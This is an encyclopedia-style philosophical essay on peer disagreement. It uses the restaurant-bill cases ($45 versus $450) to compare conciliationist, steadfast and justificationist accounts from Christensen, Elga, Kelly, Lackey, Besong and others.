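# Extreme disagreement and confidence in one's own reasoning

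## Ordinary and extreme disagreements over a restaurant bill

The epistemology of disagreement is the study of how people should change their beliefs, if at all, when they learn that someone disagrees with them. Often the answer is easy. If the other person has evidence that you lack, you should move towards their opinion, and if they are guessing, you may ignore it. The question is harder when you both have the same evidence and seem equally good at judging it. Many religious, political and philosophical disputes look like this to the people in them, and some philosophers worry that anyone who gives way to an equal will end up with no opinions on controversial matters. A disagreement is extreme when such an equal gives an answer that strikes you as absurd rather than merely mistaken.

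### The ordinary case

Much of the debate centers on an example from the philosopher David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). You and four friends have finished dinner and want to know what each of you owes. You can all see the total, and you agree to tip 20% and split the cost evenly, regardless of who drank the wine. You work out the shares in your head and get $43 each, but one friend does the same and gets $45. The two of you have done this for years. You nearly always agree, and when you haven't, she has been right as often as you. Tonight neither of you is especially tired, neither has had more wine or coffee than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual.

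Christensen concludes that you should lower your confidence in $43 and raise your confidence in $45 until they are roughly equal. Philosophers describe such changes in terms of credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Your credence that the share is $43 might have been 0.99 before your friend spoke. Afterwards it should be a little under 0.5, with about the same for $45 and a small remainder for the possibility that you are both wrong. The disagreement brings your credences in the two answers together, but it gives you no new reason to think that everyone owes $44.

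All this assumes that your friend is your epistemic peer, meaning someone you would expect, before a disagreement arises, to be as likely as you to be right about the question. Some writers define peers as people who are equal in qualities such as intelligence, care and familiarity with the evidence. Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, considered only who you would expect to be mistaken if the two of you disagreed. A long record of past bills is good evidence about that.

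Suppose that each of you gets the sum right 99 times in 100, and that your mistakes are independent of hers. Over 10,000 dinners, you would both be right 9,801 times, only you would be right 99 times, only she would be right 99 times, and you would both be wrong once. Nearly all your correct answers would therefore come at dinners where the two of you agree. When your answers differ, you are right only about half the time, even though you are right at 99% of all dinners.

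Christensen stresses that you could have worked this out before the bill came. If asked in advance who would be more likely to have slipped if you got different answers, you would have said that you were equally likely. You also knew then that, whatever happened, you would have a convincing-looking calculation supporting your own answer. Now that you have one, it is hard to see how it could make you less likely to be the one who slipped, since you had already allowed for it.

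Elga also argues against favouring yourself in a disagreement. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident at each disagreement that you had called the race correctly, then after enough disagreements you would be entitled to conclude that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that the two of you often differ. Elga calls this absurd. It would be absurd even if you had called most of the races correctly, because comparing your verdicts with your friend's could not have shown you that.

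These arguments support conciliationism, the view that disagreement with a peer generally requires you to move your credence substantially towards theirs. Elga's version is the equal weight view, on which your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have assigned, before thinking the question through, to being right if you disagreed in these circumstances. Suppose you had always thought that your friend could not add up in hot weather, and that she would be the one in error in four out of five disagreements on hot evenings. Then if you disagree on a hot evening, you should be 80% confident in your own answer. If you are 0.92 confident in an answer and a peer turns out to be 0.91 confident in the same one, her agreement is a reason to go above 0.92, so the equal weight view is not a rule of averaging.

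On steadfast views, by contrast, you may often keep your credence when a peer disagrees. In the restaurant, that would mean still thinking the share is almost certainly $43. Steadfast writers usually have weightier matters in mind. Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, argued that a philosopher can be justified in accepting a philosophical thesis that equally qualified philosophers reject, since otherwise every philosopher would have to be a sceptic.

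Conciliationists and their opponents mostly agree about the restaurant bill. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, observed that even opponents of conciliationism typically concede that you should not be significantly more confident in $43 than in $45. Thomas Kelly attacked the equal weight view in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, but still accepted that two equally placed spectators who disagree about a close finish should suspend judgment about which horse won. Katia Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, used a version of the bill case with answers of $43 and $44 and found that the critics agree you must revise. She listed Brian Weatherson and Kelly's earlier work as possible exceptions. In 2005 Kelly had argued that your opinion and your peer's cancel out and leave you with the evidence you started from, so if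 the figures on the bill do come to $43, you may keep believing it. Kelly has since rejected that argument.

The total, the tip and the number of diners are first-order evidence, which bears directly on what each person owes. You learn nothing new about them from your friend's answer. Her answer still matters because it is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well you or someone else has reasoned. Jonathan Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, lists disagreement among the standard examples, along with information about biases and mental malfunctions. Kelly points out that you are entitled to more confidence in a calculation done in the morning, wide awake, than in the same calculation done late at night, when you know you are prone to slips. Even if the steps are flawless both times, you have less reason to trust them at night.

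Christensen proposed the principle of Independence, that you must assess the other person's opinion without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. He meant it to block this argument: "The share is $43. She says it is $45. So she has made a mistake, and I need not worry about what she says." If the share is in fact $43, nothing in the argument is false, but anyone could use it against anybody. Christensen notes that as a general tactic it would let a layman dismiss large numbers of people he took to be experts.

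Independence often lets you dismiss people's opinions. You may discount your friend's $45 because she has had a lot to drink, because you checked your sum and she did not, or because she is a child just learning arithmetic. When a friend insists that her son is the best violinist in his school, you can attribute this to how parents generally see their children, which you knew about before you heard the boy play. In each case, you can explain why the other person is more likely to be wrong without relying on your own view of the disputed matter.

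### The extreme case

The extreme case differs only in that your friend says, with her usual confidence, that each person owes $450. If the shares are $43, the whole table owes $215, tip included, so her figure for one share is more than twice the cost of the entire meal.

Here Christensen thinks that you need not significantly reduce your confidence in $43 or raise your very low confidence in $450. The word "significantly" is needed because her answer very slightly raises the remote chance that someone at the table quietly ordered an extremely expensive bottle of wine and that you also badly misread the total. Otherwise you can disregard her answer.

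In Elga's version, two friends divide the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. In Vavova's, the friend says $385. A more extreme example, by Jennifer Lackey, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Two colleagues are counting who will attend a conference. One says that two people are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, and that since 2+2=4, there will be four. The other, a colleague of six years, replies that 2+2 does not equal 4. Philosophers also discuss a friend who insists that 2+2=5, and a friend who denies that anyone else is at the table when you can see a third person sitting there.

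Christensen is a little wary of intuitions about cases as far-fetched as these last ones, with some reason, since it is hard to picture an honest, sober adult on the other side of the disagreement. The restaurant case is a better test. Elga's $280 is exactly ten times $28, so a competent person could reach it by misplacing a decimal point.

Vavova reports that everyone agrees you do not have to revise your opinion in the extreme case. Kelly calls it incredible that you could be unreasonable for not treating a patently absurd answer and a sensible one even-handedly.

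A person can be your peer and still say $450. Her record is as good as yours, and, as Kelly points out, you might have arbitrarily strong evidence that someone is your peer yet hear an absurd answer from them one evening. When you hear $450, you demote her, that is, you stop treating her as a peer on the question in dispute. This seems right, while demoting her over $45 would seem high-handed. Saying that she is no longer your peer only restates the demotion, without explaining why it seems right in one case and not the other.

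The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. You might think that an acquaintance, Taylor, is as likely as you to judge correctly whether the planet is warming. You might also think that if Taylor denied it, there would be a 95% chance that you were right. These opinions are consistent because you think Taylor is very unlikely to deny it. In the same way, you trust your friend as much as yourself, but you would bet heavily against her if she gave an answer like $450. But if the 95% comes from your own case for thinking that the planet is warming, it rests on what Taylor would be disputing.

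### The puzzle

Suppose someone at the table asks why you are so sure that your friend is wrong. The natural reply, as Christensen says, is that $450 can't be right because it is more than the whole bill. That is a good reply, but it is also your reason for disbelieving $450. You reached a conclusion by thinking about the share, noticed that your friend denies it, and counted the denial against her. The argument "It's $43, so she is wrong" has the same form, and Independence was meant to rule that argument out.

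So there are three claims, each of them plausible, that cannot all be true:

1. You must assess your friend's answer without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question.
2. You may dismiss her answer of $450.
3. Your only ground for dismissing it is your own reasoning about whether the share could be $450.

Hardly anyone wants to give up the second claim. Someone who gives up the first must explain why you may not also dismiss $45, since your own reasoning counts against that answer too. Someone who keeps the first must deny the third and find another ground for dismissing $450, one that does not also apply to $45. Kelly thinks the case is, at least on its face, an embarrassment for the equal weight view. It is also awkward for the critics, because they accept the verdict on $45 and so cannot simply say that you may always trust your own arithmetic.

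Neither your certainty nor the size of the gap explains why you may dismiss your friend's answer when it is $450 but not when it is $45. You are no doubt more certain that the share is not $450 than that it is $43. But Christensen replies that in the ordinary case you might well have been right 99% of the time and still had to treat the two answers alike, so high certainty is not enough. An answer of $450 is also much further from yours than $45 is, but the gap would be just as wide if your friend had the correct figure and you had misplaced a decimal point.

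Philosophers have offered four better explanations. Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement’s epistemic significance*, holds that you may stand firm when your confidence was highly justified to begin with and you know some things about yourself, such as that you are alert and sincere, better than you can know them about your friend. Christensen and Elga keep Independence and argue that you can show that your friend is more likely to be the one in error without using the disputed reasoning. Kelly counts your reasoning about the bill as part of your evidence, and thinks that here it is strong enough to leave her opinion with almost no weight. Vavova thinks the explanation lies in what you expected before dinner, not in your confidence. You would have thought it more likely that your friend was joking or drunk than that she had honestly arrived at such a figure.

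The same question comes up over estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will drive humanity extinct, which range from near zero to near 99%. People at each end may find the other figure absurd, and they need to know whether their disagreement is extreme, like the one over a $450 share of the bill, or ordinary, like the one over a $45 share.

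## The view that justified confidence allows you to hold firm

Lackey's explanation of why you may dismiss $450 but not $45 is part of a general theory of when disagreement matters. She calls people who think you may go on believing what a peer denies nonconformists and their opponents conformists, and she thinks both are wrong. In a longer 2010 version of the argument, she holds that how far you must revise a belief depends on how much justified confidence you had in it beforehand, together with what you know about your own condition. She calls this the justificationist view. On this view, you may never keep a belief merely because it is yours or because you reasoned correctly to it, and you never have to revise it substantially merely because a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as your own.

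Justified confidence is high credence supported by your evidence. A feeling of certainty alone does not count, and Besong notes in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that confidence that exceeds your justification gives you no grounds for holding firm. But you needn't be justified in feeling absolutely certain. Lackey thinks you can be confident enough to hold firm about the address of a restaurant where you have eaten for fifteen years. She allows that you may have to revise your belief a little if your justified confidence is only moderately high. Besong complains that she never explains how to tell very high from moderately high confidence.

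### How the view works

In one of Lackey's cases, she is eating lunch at home with Edwin and Estelle, her longtime roommates. She asks Edwin to pass Estelle the wine, and he replies that Estelle isn't here today. He seems sincere, and until now Lackey has had no reason to doubt his eyesight or his state of mind. Barker's *Disagreement and Deep Disagreement* sets out how she can reason from there.

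Anyone whose eyes and mind were working at all properly would be extremely unlikely to be wrong about who is at the table. That is why Lackey is so confident before the disagreement, and why her confidence is justified. But the same is true of Edwin, so the two should hardly ever disagree about this. If they do, something is probably seriously wrong with one of them.

She then has to work out which of them has gone wrong. She knows whether she has been drinking, how she slept, and whether she has a history of hallucinations or memory lapses. She knows much less about these things in Edwin, even though they live together. Lackey calls such self-knowledge personal information, which also includes knowing that you are not depressed, exhausted or suffering from the side effects of a prescribed drug. It lets her rule out many of the ways she might have gone wrong, but not the corresponding ways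 Edwin might have. So she concludes that the trouble is probably with him and demotes him, and his remark no longer gives her a reason to doubt that Estelle is there.

Epistemologists call Edwin's remark a defeater, something that takes away your justification for a belief. Lackey's personal information defeats that defeater, and she insists that high confidence is not enough without such information. She writes that refusing to revise your belief is "little more than dogmatic egotism" unless something indicates that you are better placed than the other person.

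This reasoning doesn't apply to a disagreement over a share of $45, because people make mistakes in mental arithmetic even when nothing much is wrong. You might be slightly more tired than you realise, or have hurried, or have drunk half a glass too much. As Barker points out, people don't know their own state precisely enough to rule these out. So you can't infer that your friend made the mistake, and Lackey agrees with the conciliationists that you should revise your belief.

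Some invented figures show how much confidence personal information alone can justify. Suppose that at any given lunch, one person in 10,000 is impaired enough to be wrong about who is at the table, and that what Lackey knows about her own sleep, sobriety and so on reduces the chance in her case to one in 100,000. When she and Edwin disagree, he is about ten times as likely as she is to be the impaired one, so she should be about 91% confident that Estelle is there. To be 99.9% confident, she would have to be a thousand times less likely than Edwin to be impaired.

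A confidence of 91% is well below near-certainty, yet Lackey says that she may keep her belief "with the same degree of credence". She could get closer to near-certainty by considering whether Edwin is joking, since she knows that she isn't. Christensen counts knowledge of your own sincerity as personal information too. Or she could count seeing Estelle as evidence in addition to what she knows about her own reliability. Conciliationists can accept the appeal to sincerity, but not the appeal to what she sees, because that is what Edwin disputes.

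### Arithmetic, a restaurant and a bird

Lackey's reasoning works best for elementary arithmetic. When a colleague of six years denies that 2+2=4, it is hard to think of an ordinary mistake that would explain it. Either something is wrong with his mind or he doesn't mean what he says, and you know more about your own mental state and sincerity than about his.

In Lackey's case Directions, she has lived in Chicago for fifteen years and often eats at My Thai, a restaurant on Michigan Avenue. Her neighbour Jack moved into her building the same weekend she did, knows the city as well as she does, and sometimes runs into her at My Thai. One day she tells him she is on her way there, and he says it is on State Street. Neither has ever had reason to suspect the other's memory. Lackey thinks she may keep believing it is on Michigan Avenue.

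Barker changes the case so that she knows the address only from Google Maps. She might be just as confident, and just as justified, but knowing that she is sober and rested would not rule out a mistake in the map, so she could no longer blame the disagreement on Jack. High justified confidence therefore allows someone to hold firm only when personal information can rule out the likely sources of error. Even the original case is less clear than the one about arithmetic, because sober and rested people occasionally mix up the names of two streets they know well.

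In the third case, Lackey glances out of a library window, glimpses a bird, and hastily concludes that a magpie has flown past. Her friend Eva, who was looking out at the same moment, says nothing flew by. Lackey grants that after such a brief glimpse she can't be highly confident that it was a magpie, or even a bird, since it might have been a bat or a very large insect. But she can be highly confident that something flew by, so she may hold firm against Eva on that point.

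The same distinction applies to the restaurant bill. Your belief that each share is exactly $43 is like the belief about the magpie, since a small slip could easily make it wrong. Your belief that a share is less than the whole bill is like the belief that something flew by. Your friend's answer of $45 conflicts only with the belief about the exact figure, while $450 conflicts with both. This is an advantage over theories that give every disagreement with a peer the same weight. The distinction also explains why you can dismiss $450 without being any surer of $43 than you were in the ordinary case.

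Personal information helps you less here than it does at lunch with Edwin. Your friend could say $450 without being drunk or hallucinating, because she may have misplaced a decimal point. Knowing that you slept well does not show that the mistake is hers. You have the advantage because you have compared the figure with the total and she apparently hasn't. Lackey's account needs to cover that kind of knowledge as well as knowledge about drink, sleep and medication.

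### Whether the cases refute Independence

Lackey concludes from cases like these that Christensen should give up Independence. Before your colleague denied that 2+2=4, you had no reason to suspect that anything was wrong with him, and you suspect it now only because you are sure of what he denies. Christensen quotes Ernest Sosa on a similar case: "Only based on our disagreement can I now demote him."

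Barker reads the view differently. Lackey's high confidence prompts her to look for an explanation, but she attributes the disagreement to a problem with Edwin because she knows how much she has drunk and how well she has slept. That knowledge doesn't depend on whether Estelle is at the table. On this reading, Lackey can hold firm without violating Independence. Christensen, who adopted the idea of personal information from her, also thinks it is compatible with Independence.

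In the lunch case, if Lackey relies only on how rarely people are wrong about such things and on what she knows about herself, she can be fairly confident that Edwin is wrong without assuming that Estelle is present. How confident she can be depends on how much better she knows her own condition than his. If that difference is modest, she can keep all her original credence only by also relying on what she sees across the table, which would violate Independence. But the intuition that she may dismiss Edwin's remark doesn't settle whether she may keep all of her credence or only most of it, so the cases alone do not refute Independence.

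### When the other person has new evidence

So far, the other person has only stated a contrary opinion. In real disagreements people also give their reasons, and Besong argues that Lackey's view then lets you be dogmatic. He calls a belief a conviction if you had very high justified confidence in it before the disagreement. On the reading of Lackey he thinks most natural, a peer's disagreement never obliges you to give up a conviction as long as you know more about your own mental condition than about the other person's. He calls this principle Immunity. Since people nearly always know more about themselves, Immunity would protect convictions in nearly every dispute.

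Besong tests the principle with a case adapted from Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson's example of the thief Tom Grabit. Keith sees a man walk into the library and hide a book under his coat. He is sure the man is Tom, whom he has often seen in his classes. He calls out Tom's name, and the man runs away. Keith later tells his colleague Terence, who has also taught Tom. Terence says it can't have been Tom, because Tom had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away. Terence has also heard that Tom has an identical twin, John, who for all Terence knows was in the library that day. Keith remains just as confident as before that the thief was Tom.

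Immunity allows Keith to ignore the twin. Keith had excellent grounds for his original belief, since he recognised the man's face and saw him bolt at the sound of the name, and he knows more about his own mental condition than about Terence's. But ignoring the twin seems irrational, because Keith should at least become less sure.

A defender of Lackey might reply that Terence is not Keith's peer, because Terence has better evidence. Besong thinks their evidence is about equally good. If a colleague told you he was leaving town on Friday morning and you saw him in the office that afternoon, you would trust your eyes and suppose he had missed his flight. Keith can also explain away Terence's evidence, because Tom might have invented the conference and the twin to cover a theft he was planning.

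Another possible reply is that Lackey means to describe only the force of the disagreement itself, not any new facts that come out during it. But she wants her view to apply to everyday disagreements, in which people know different things. She says that if peers had to have everything in common, they would be more like "epistemic clones". Besong argues that it would also be arbitrary to let people differ in what they know about their own health while ignoring differences in what they know about the question.

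He then continues the story of the bird. When Lackey insists that something flew by, Eva isn't surprised. She explains that engineering students have been testing holograms all over campus. Last week she thought she saw a dog among the bookcases, and a friend who saw no dog told her about the holograms, which also include a raccoon, a bear and a bird. They are visible only from certain angles. Eva suggests that Lackey suspend judgment about whether anything was really there.

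Besong finds it dogmatic to keep insisting that something flew by. But if Lackey has already concluded that something is wrong with Eva, she also has a reason to distrust what Eva says about holograms. Immunity therefore lets Lackey discount evidence because it comes from Eva, even though that evidence should change her mind.

This is a good objection to Immunity, but Lackey has some reply. She says you may keep your belief only until you acquire a further reason that cancels your personal information, and the holograms seem to be such a reason. A hologram or an identical twin can deceive someone who is sober and rested, so once either is a real possibility, the disagreement no longer suggests that anyone is impaired. Eva's story also explains how she could have looked out of the same window, in perfect health, and seen nothing. Lackey demoted Eva because impairment seemed the best explanation,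 and that reason weakens as Eva's story becomes more credible. Besong would answer that this reply gives up Immunity, since your right to hold firm would then depend on the best explanation of the disagreement and not on confidence and personal information alone.

He also considers a revised rule, which lets you hold firm only if the other person's evidence would not undermine your belief if it were true. Under this rule, Keith and Lackey would have to give way. But suppose that you and your friend Joe often split the bill at lunch. Today you calculate $12 each and he calculates $15. You each redo the sum on a calculator and get your original answer again. Most philosophers, Lackey among them, think that you may stick to $12. Yet Joe's evidence is that he remembers doing the sum correctly on a calculator. If that is true, you are wrong, so the revised rule would require you to suspend judgment.

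You can discount the other person's evidence too easily under Immunity, but you must treat it as established fact under the repaired rule. Besong concludes that an adequate view must specify how strongly to believe what a peer reports.

### When the other person's error is the best explanation

Besong finds a more cautious view in the work of Michael Bergmann. On this view, high justified confidence and personal information allow you to hold firm only when the most rational response is to believe that the other person is mistaken. Keith must give way because a twin explains his disagreement with Terence at least as well as any fault in Terence does. You may still dismiss a colleague who denies that 2+2=4. Besong allows that Lackey may have meant something like this, since she once suggested that her view might amount to asking whether the other person's error best explains the disagreement.

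Under a principle Bergmann proposed in 2009, you are no longer justified in your belief if learning of the disagreement makes you, or should make you, disbelieve or seriously doubt that you are more trustworthy than the other person about the disputed claim on this occasion. Otherwise you are still justified. Bergmann did not try to specify when you should have such doubts, explaining, "I don't think there are many uncontroversial answers available", but went on to judge particular cases.

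Besong regards this as a serious gap. To decide whether you may hold firm against Jack about My Thai, you need to know how much weight your memory deserves compared with his word. Someone who accepts Bergmann's principle could say that you may hold firm because your memory deserves more weight, or that you may not because the two deserve equal weight. A probabilistic model would not help by itself, because you would still have to supply the probabilities.

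One way to fill the gap is to say that you may hold firm whenever, on reflection, the other person still seems wrong to you. Lackey herself rejects such conditions because they would excuse biased and dogmatic people, who always think the other person is wrong. Besong also considers letting you hold firm when you are justified in believing that the other person has less right to be confident than you do, but he asks whether you may use your original reasoning to show this. If you always may, you can dismiss anyone who contradicts a conviction, and the moderate view is hardly different from Immunity. Ruling this out entirely means accepting something like Independence, and you may then have to give way in cases where Lackey and Bergmann wanted to hold firm.

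Besong is right that the moderate reading does not specify when its condition is met. But it still gives some guidance where people know how often different kinds of mistake occur. Everyone knows that mental arithmetic often goes wrong and that sober adults do not sincerely deny that 2+2=4, and you can use these facts without settling the dispute. People do not agree on which mistakes are common in politics or philosophy. Barker adds that a healthy person can easily be wrong about politics, economics or the time a movie starts, so on Lackey's view most disagreements still require you to revise your beliefs. He thinks this removes much of her view's appeal for people who turned to it to avoid giving up their controversial opinions. However, this loss of appeal is no evidence that the view is false.

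Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, doubts that your level of justified confidence can determine how far you should revise. If you are almost certain of something because you think it is uncontroversial, you may be right to become much less certain as soon as anyone objects. He argues that how far you should revise depends instead on how firmly you have established your own reliability compared with the other person's. Suppose David, whom you barely know but had thought sensible, tells you that disguised lizards run the world. You had very little evidence for your guess that he was as reliable as you are, so you can easily lower your estimate of him. You know a great deal about your own record, so his remark should hardly affect your estimate of yourself.

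Worsnip gives figures adapted from an example by Roger White. You know that you are right 90% of the time, and you think that someone else is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, but you have no idea which. On a yes-or-no question, the chance that the two of you will disagree is 22% if her reliability is 85%, 18% if it is 90%, and 14% if it is 95%. So a disagreement makes the lowest figure more likely. But if you began by thinking the three equally likely, one disagreement lowers your estimate of her reliability only from 90% to about 89.3%. A single disagreement could justify dismissing her answer only if you began far less sure of her reliability.

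Worsnip also thinks Lackey's account seems to violate conditionalization, the rule that when you learn something, you should adopt the credence you previously had on the supposition that it was true. Lackey appears to accept that if you regard someone as equally reliable, your credence that you are right, on the supposition that you disagree, should be 0.5. But she denies that you must move to 0.5 when you do disagree. Worsnip replies that the earlier credence need not have been 0.5, because the disagreement could itself show that the other person is less reliable than you thought. You might be 90% confident in someone's answers to math questions, but less confident in an answer she sang while emptying a bucket of anchovies over her head.

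Lackey could adopt this reply and say that you always expected to stop trusting a colleague who denied that 2+2=4. But Worsnip's own measure doesn't explain the difference between $45 and $450. You have watched your friend split bills for years, so you have established her reliability equally firmly whether she says $45 or $450. The reason for trusting her less when she says $450 has to come from the answer itself.

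## The view that the other person's error can be shown without the disputed reasoning

Christensen and Elga both think that you can dismiss your friend's answer of $450 without violating Independence. You may consider how you reached your answer, how your friend probably reached hers, and how often people go wrong when they reason in those ways, as long as you don't reason from the conclusion that the share is $43.

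### The common-sense check

Christensen pointed out in 2007 that your own sum isn't your only reason to reject $450. You also noticed that one person's share can't be larger than the whole bill. This check, which children learn in middle school, is much harder to get wrong than mental arithmetic. Your friend probably hasn't made it, because if she had compared $450 with the $215 total, she would almost certainly have seen that something was wrong and started again. You rejected $450 using a very reliable method, while she reached it by doing one sum in her head, so the best explanation of the disagreement is that she made a mistake.

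Christensen credits Adam Wager with observing that if you had got $450 yourself and then compared it with the total, you would have rejected your answer at once. You would do so because you trust the comparison more than anyone's calculation, including your own.

No such check can settle whether $43 or $45 is right, because both are believable shares of a bill that size and each of you has only a single mental sum to support your answer. The check rules out $450 but doesn't show that $43 is right. It leaves you about as confident in $43 as you were before your friend spoke, because a misplaced decimal point in her sum doesn't suggest a mistake in yours.

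Christensen admits that people wouldn't naturally put it like this and would just say that $450 is more than the whole bill. He thinks that remark misdescribes your grounds for blaming her, which rest on "considerations about my reasoning, but not on that reasoning itself".

This distinction can look like a rationalization. Perhaps you dismiss $450 simply because it is so obviously wrong, and you mention the reliability of your method only to sound impartial. To address this suspicion, Christensen looks for cases in which you are just as certain, or the matter seems just as obvious, but you have no reason to think your method was better than your friend's.

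One example concerns a lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket carries three six-digit numbers, and it wins if they add up to the number in the newspaper. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket in your head and find no match, so you are at least 99.9999% confident that she has lost. Then she adds them up and says she has won. Christensen thinks that if she isn't joking, you should become far less confident.

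Suppose that each of you makes a mistake in 3% of such sums, and that a mistake is equally likely to produce any of a million totals. If the ticket won, a one-in-a-million event happened and you made a mistake. If it lost, your friend made a mistake and happened to get the winning number, which is also a one-in-a-million coincidence. These possibilities are about equally likely, so you should be only about 50% confident that she has lost.

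Christensen also imagines that you and your friend can both tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime, much as some people with savant syndrome do difficult calculations without knowing how. You are both very rarely wrong. One number immediately looks prime to you and not prime to her. If she is sober, rested and serious, you should become less confident that it is prime, even though it still looks prime to you.

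The prime number example is the better reply to the suspicion. In it, you are a savant whose answer seems as plain to you as the fact that a share can't exceed the bill, but you aren't entitled to dismiss your friend's answer. The relevant difference from the bill case seems to be that she used the same method as you. But the example is far-fetched, and a critic could fairly doubt that anyone has reliable intuitions about what such a savant should believe.

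Fumerton (2010) gives a more familiar example in *You Can't Trust a Philosopher*. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host then opens another door with nothing behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but Fumerton was at first sure that it made no difference, and most people to whom he explains the puzzle insist on the same. He remains confident because, although they have the same information, he has worked through a line of thought that they haven't, and he expects they would agree if they did. His grounds include his own change of mind, which he can cite without assuming that switching is better. Similarly, you can explain your friend's $450 by a step that she left out.

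### Elga's formula

Elga's solution doesn't require you to know which step your friend left out. If a good weather forecaster is confident that it will snow tomorrow, you will expect snow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, you will conclude that she is crazy. Elga uses this example to show that it is hardly ever reasonable to trust someone no matter what they say. Your trust in your friend's arithmetic also has limits, which you could have stated before dinner.

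The equal weight view takes account of these limits through a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. Elga's formula is:

*new probability that you are right = prior probability that you would be right, given that you disagree in circumstances C*

The prior probability is the one you had before you thought the question through and heard your friend's opinion. C is whatever you have learned about the circumstances of the disagreement.

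"Before" needn't refer to an earlier time, because you may have settled a question years before you met your friend, when you had no opinion of her. So Elga asks what you would think of her now if you set aside your reasoning about that question. He compares this to asking someone who knows Jennifer Lopez both from the tabloids and in person how trustworthy Lopez seems apart from what the tabloids say.

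For a disagreement about a multiplication problem, the circumstances might include how much scratch paper each of you had, how much coffee you had each drunk, how confident you each felt and, if your friend often forgets to carry 1s, whether the problem involved carrying many of them. They can also include how absurd each of you finds the other's answer. They cannot include the detailed steps of your calculation, because you would have to work through those steps to judge who would be right given them, and your judgment would then no longer be prior to your reasoning. Without this restriction, you could use your own calculation to dismiss anyone who disagreed, and Elga notes that his view would amount to no more than conditionalization.

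In Elga's version of the extreme case, the two answers are $28 and $280. You learn that you and your friend disagree, and also that her answer strikes you as insane. You are much surer that her answer is wrong than that yours is right. Before doing the sum, you would have put your chance of being right in a disagreement at 50%, but you would probably have put it much higher for a disagreement in which her answer struck you as insane. Elga thinks you should now adopt that higher figure. His reply assumes that you have no matching information about how your answer strikes her.

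Elga says only that it is natural to assume you would have trusted your own sense of absurdity. In arithmetic, Christensen's check gives you a reason to trust it. People usually find a figure absurd because they have compared it with something they know, such as the total, and such comparisons seldom mislead them. A track record would also give you a reason. If the answers that struck you as absurd at past dinners nearly always turned out to be wrong, you can rely on that record without using tonight's calculation. On a subject where your sense of absurdity has no such record, you can still apply the formula, but the result will be no more reliable than the expectation you start with.

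It is also hard to say what you must set aside, because you can't see that $450 is too much without looking at the total, and the total is part of your evidence about the share. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* restates his principle so that you don't have to forget the bill. Suppose you know that your friend is especially bad at sums with 7s, and tonight's bill contains three 7s. You should be allowed to take this into account, although you learned about the 7s from the bill. You must set aside the direct support the figures give your answer, but you may still use the fact that you reached that answer and facts about how you reached it. Christensen suggests thinking of yourself as a measuring device and asking how likely something is to be true, given that a device in your condition has indicated that it is.

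Christensen applies this to a doctor called Freny, who uses a blood test to rule out one disease by a simple inference and another by complicated statistical reasoning. She draws both conclusions correctly, then learns that someone has given her a drug that impairs complicated statistical reasoning but not simple inferences. Christensen thinks she should stay confident in the first conclusion and lose confidence in the second, even though both rest on the same blood test. In the same way, a possible slip in your mental arithmetic casts doubt on the share being $43, but hardly any on it being less than the total.

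### Careful Checking

If your friend insists that she has compared $450 with the total and that it looks fine to her, you can't explain the disagreement by saying she skipped a step. Christensen discussed a less bizarre disagreement of this kind in 2011, in a case he calls Careful Checking.

The answers are again $43 and $45. This time you work out the share with pencil and paper and check it. You then do it again on a well-tested calculator and check the result in several ways. You feel alert throughout and get $43 every time. Your friend has also been writing down figures and pressing buttons. She announces $45, and assures you that she worked slowly, felt clear-headed and got the same answer repeatedly. Many people think you needn't lower your confidence much, and Christensen largely agrees.

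Christensen explains this much as Lackey explains the disagreement with Edwin over lunch. Two people who both do an easy sum this carefully should hardly ever get different answers, so if they do, something strange is probably going on with one of them. That person may have had a bizarre mental malfunction, may be drunk or exhausted and only pretending to check, or may be joking, lying for the thrill of it, or conducting a psychological experiment.

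Your personal information rules out many possible explanations of the error in your own case but not in the other person's, so her answer is more likely to be wrong. A few kinds of mental malfunction give no warning, but Christensen thinks most come with signs such as dizziness or patterns moving on the wall.

This argument doesn't rely on your answer of $43. Christensen points out that you could have made it before doing any calculation, or even before seeing the bill. You might have reasoned, "If we both check this carefully and still disagree, one of us is probably impaired or insincere. I can largely rule that out for myself, but not for her. So I should trust my own answer." This reasoning doesn't beg the question against $45, because you wouldn't yet know which of you would give that answer.

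Frances, in *The Reflective Epistemic Renegade*, reaches the same verdict about a similar case. Six friends split a $288 bill equally. Frances calculates that each share is $48, and Joe calculates $46. If Frances did the sum quickly in his head, he should suspend judgment. But suppose both did the long division carefully on paper, and Frances knows that he is sober, rested and alert, and has good reason to think that Joe isn't joking. Frances may have made a mistake despite his care, or be drunk or sluggish without noticing, or something may be wrong with Joe. He thinks the last is the most likely, because he knows his own condition better than Joe's. If Joe protests that he is fine, Frances will guess that Joe is saving face or fooling himself.

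Frances says that he is "merely going by the impersonal odds", though this may sound like favouritism. Suppose you haven't seen the bill, and you watch Joe and another friend, Moe, work it out with equal care. Joe gets $46 and Moe gets $48. If you have much better evidence that Moe is sober and alert than that Joe is, you should trust Moe's answer more. If you are Moe, you still have better evidence about your own condition than about Joe's, so you should still trust your own answer more.

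Frances argues the same way about a case from the philosopher Richard Feldman. You look out of an office window and plainly see someone in a blue coat. Your companion looks out of the same window and says that nobody is there. Feldman thinks you should conclude that something odd is going on and suspend judgment about whether anyone is there. Frances agrees that something odd is going on but thinks that, if your companion isn't joking, something is more likely to be wrong with your companion than with you.

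Fumerton imagines a colleague who denies that 2+2=4. If he could rule out a joke or a lie, he might suspect that they disagreed only about words, since a philosopher could hold that the property of being 2+2 is different from the property of being 4. To accept that the colleague really disagreed with him, he would have to conclude that the colleague was crazy, and then he would have no reason to care what the colleague believed.

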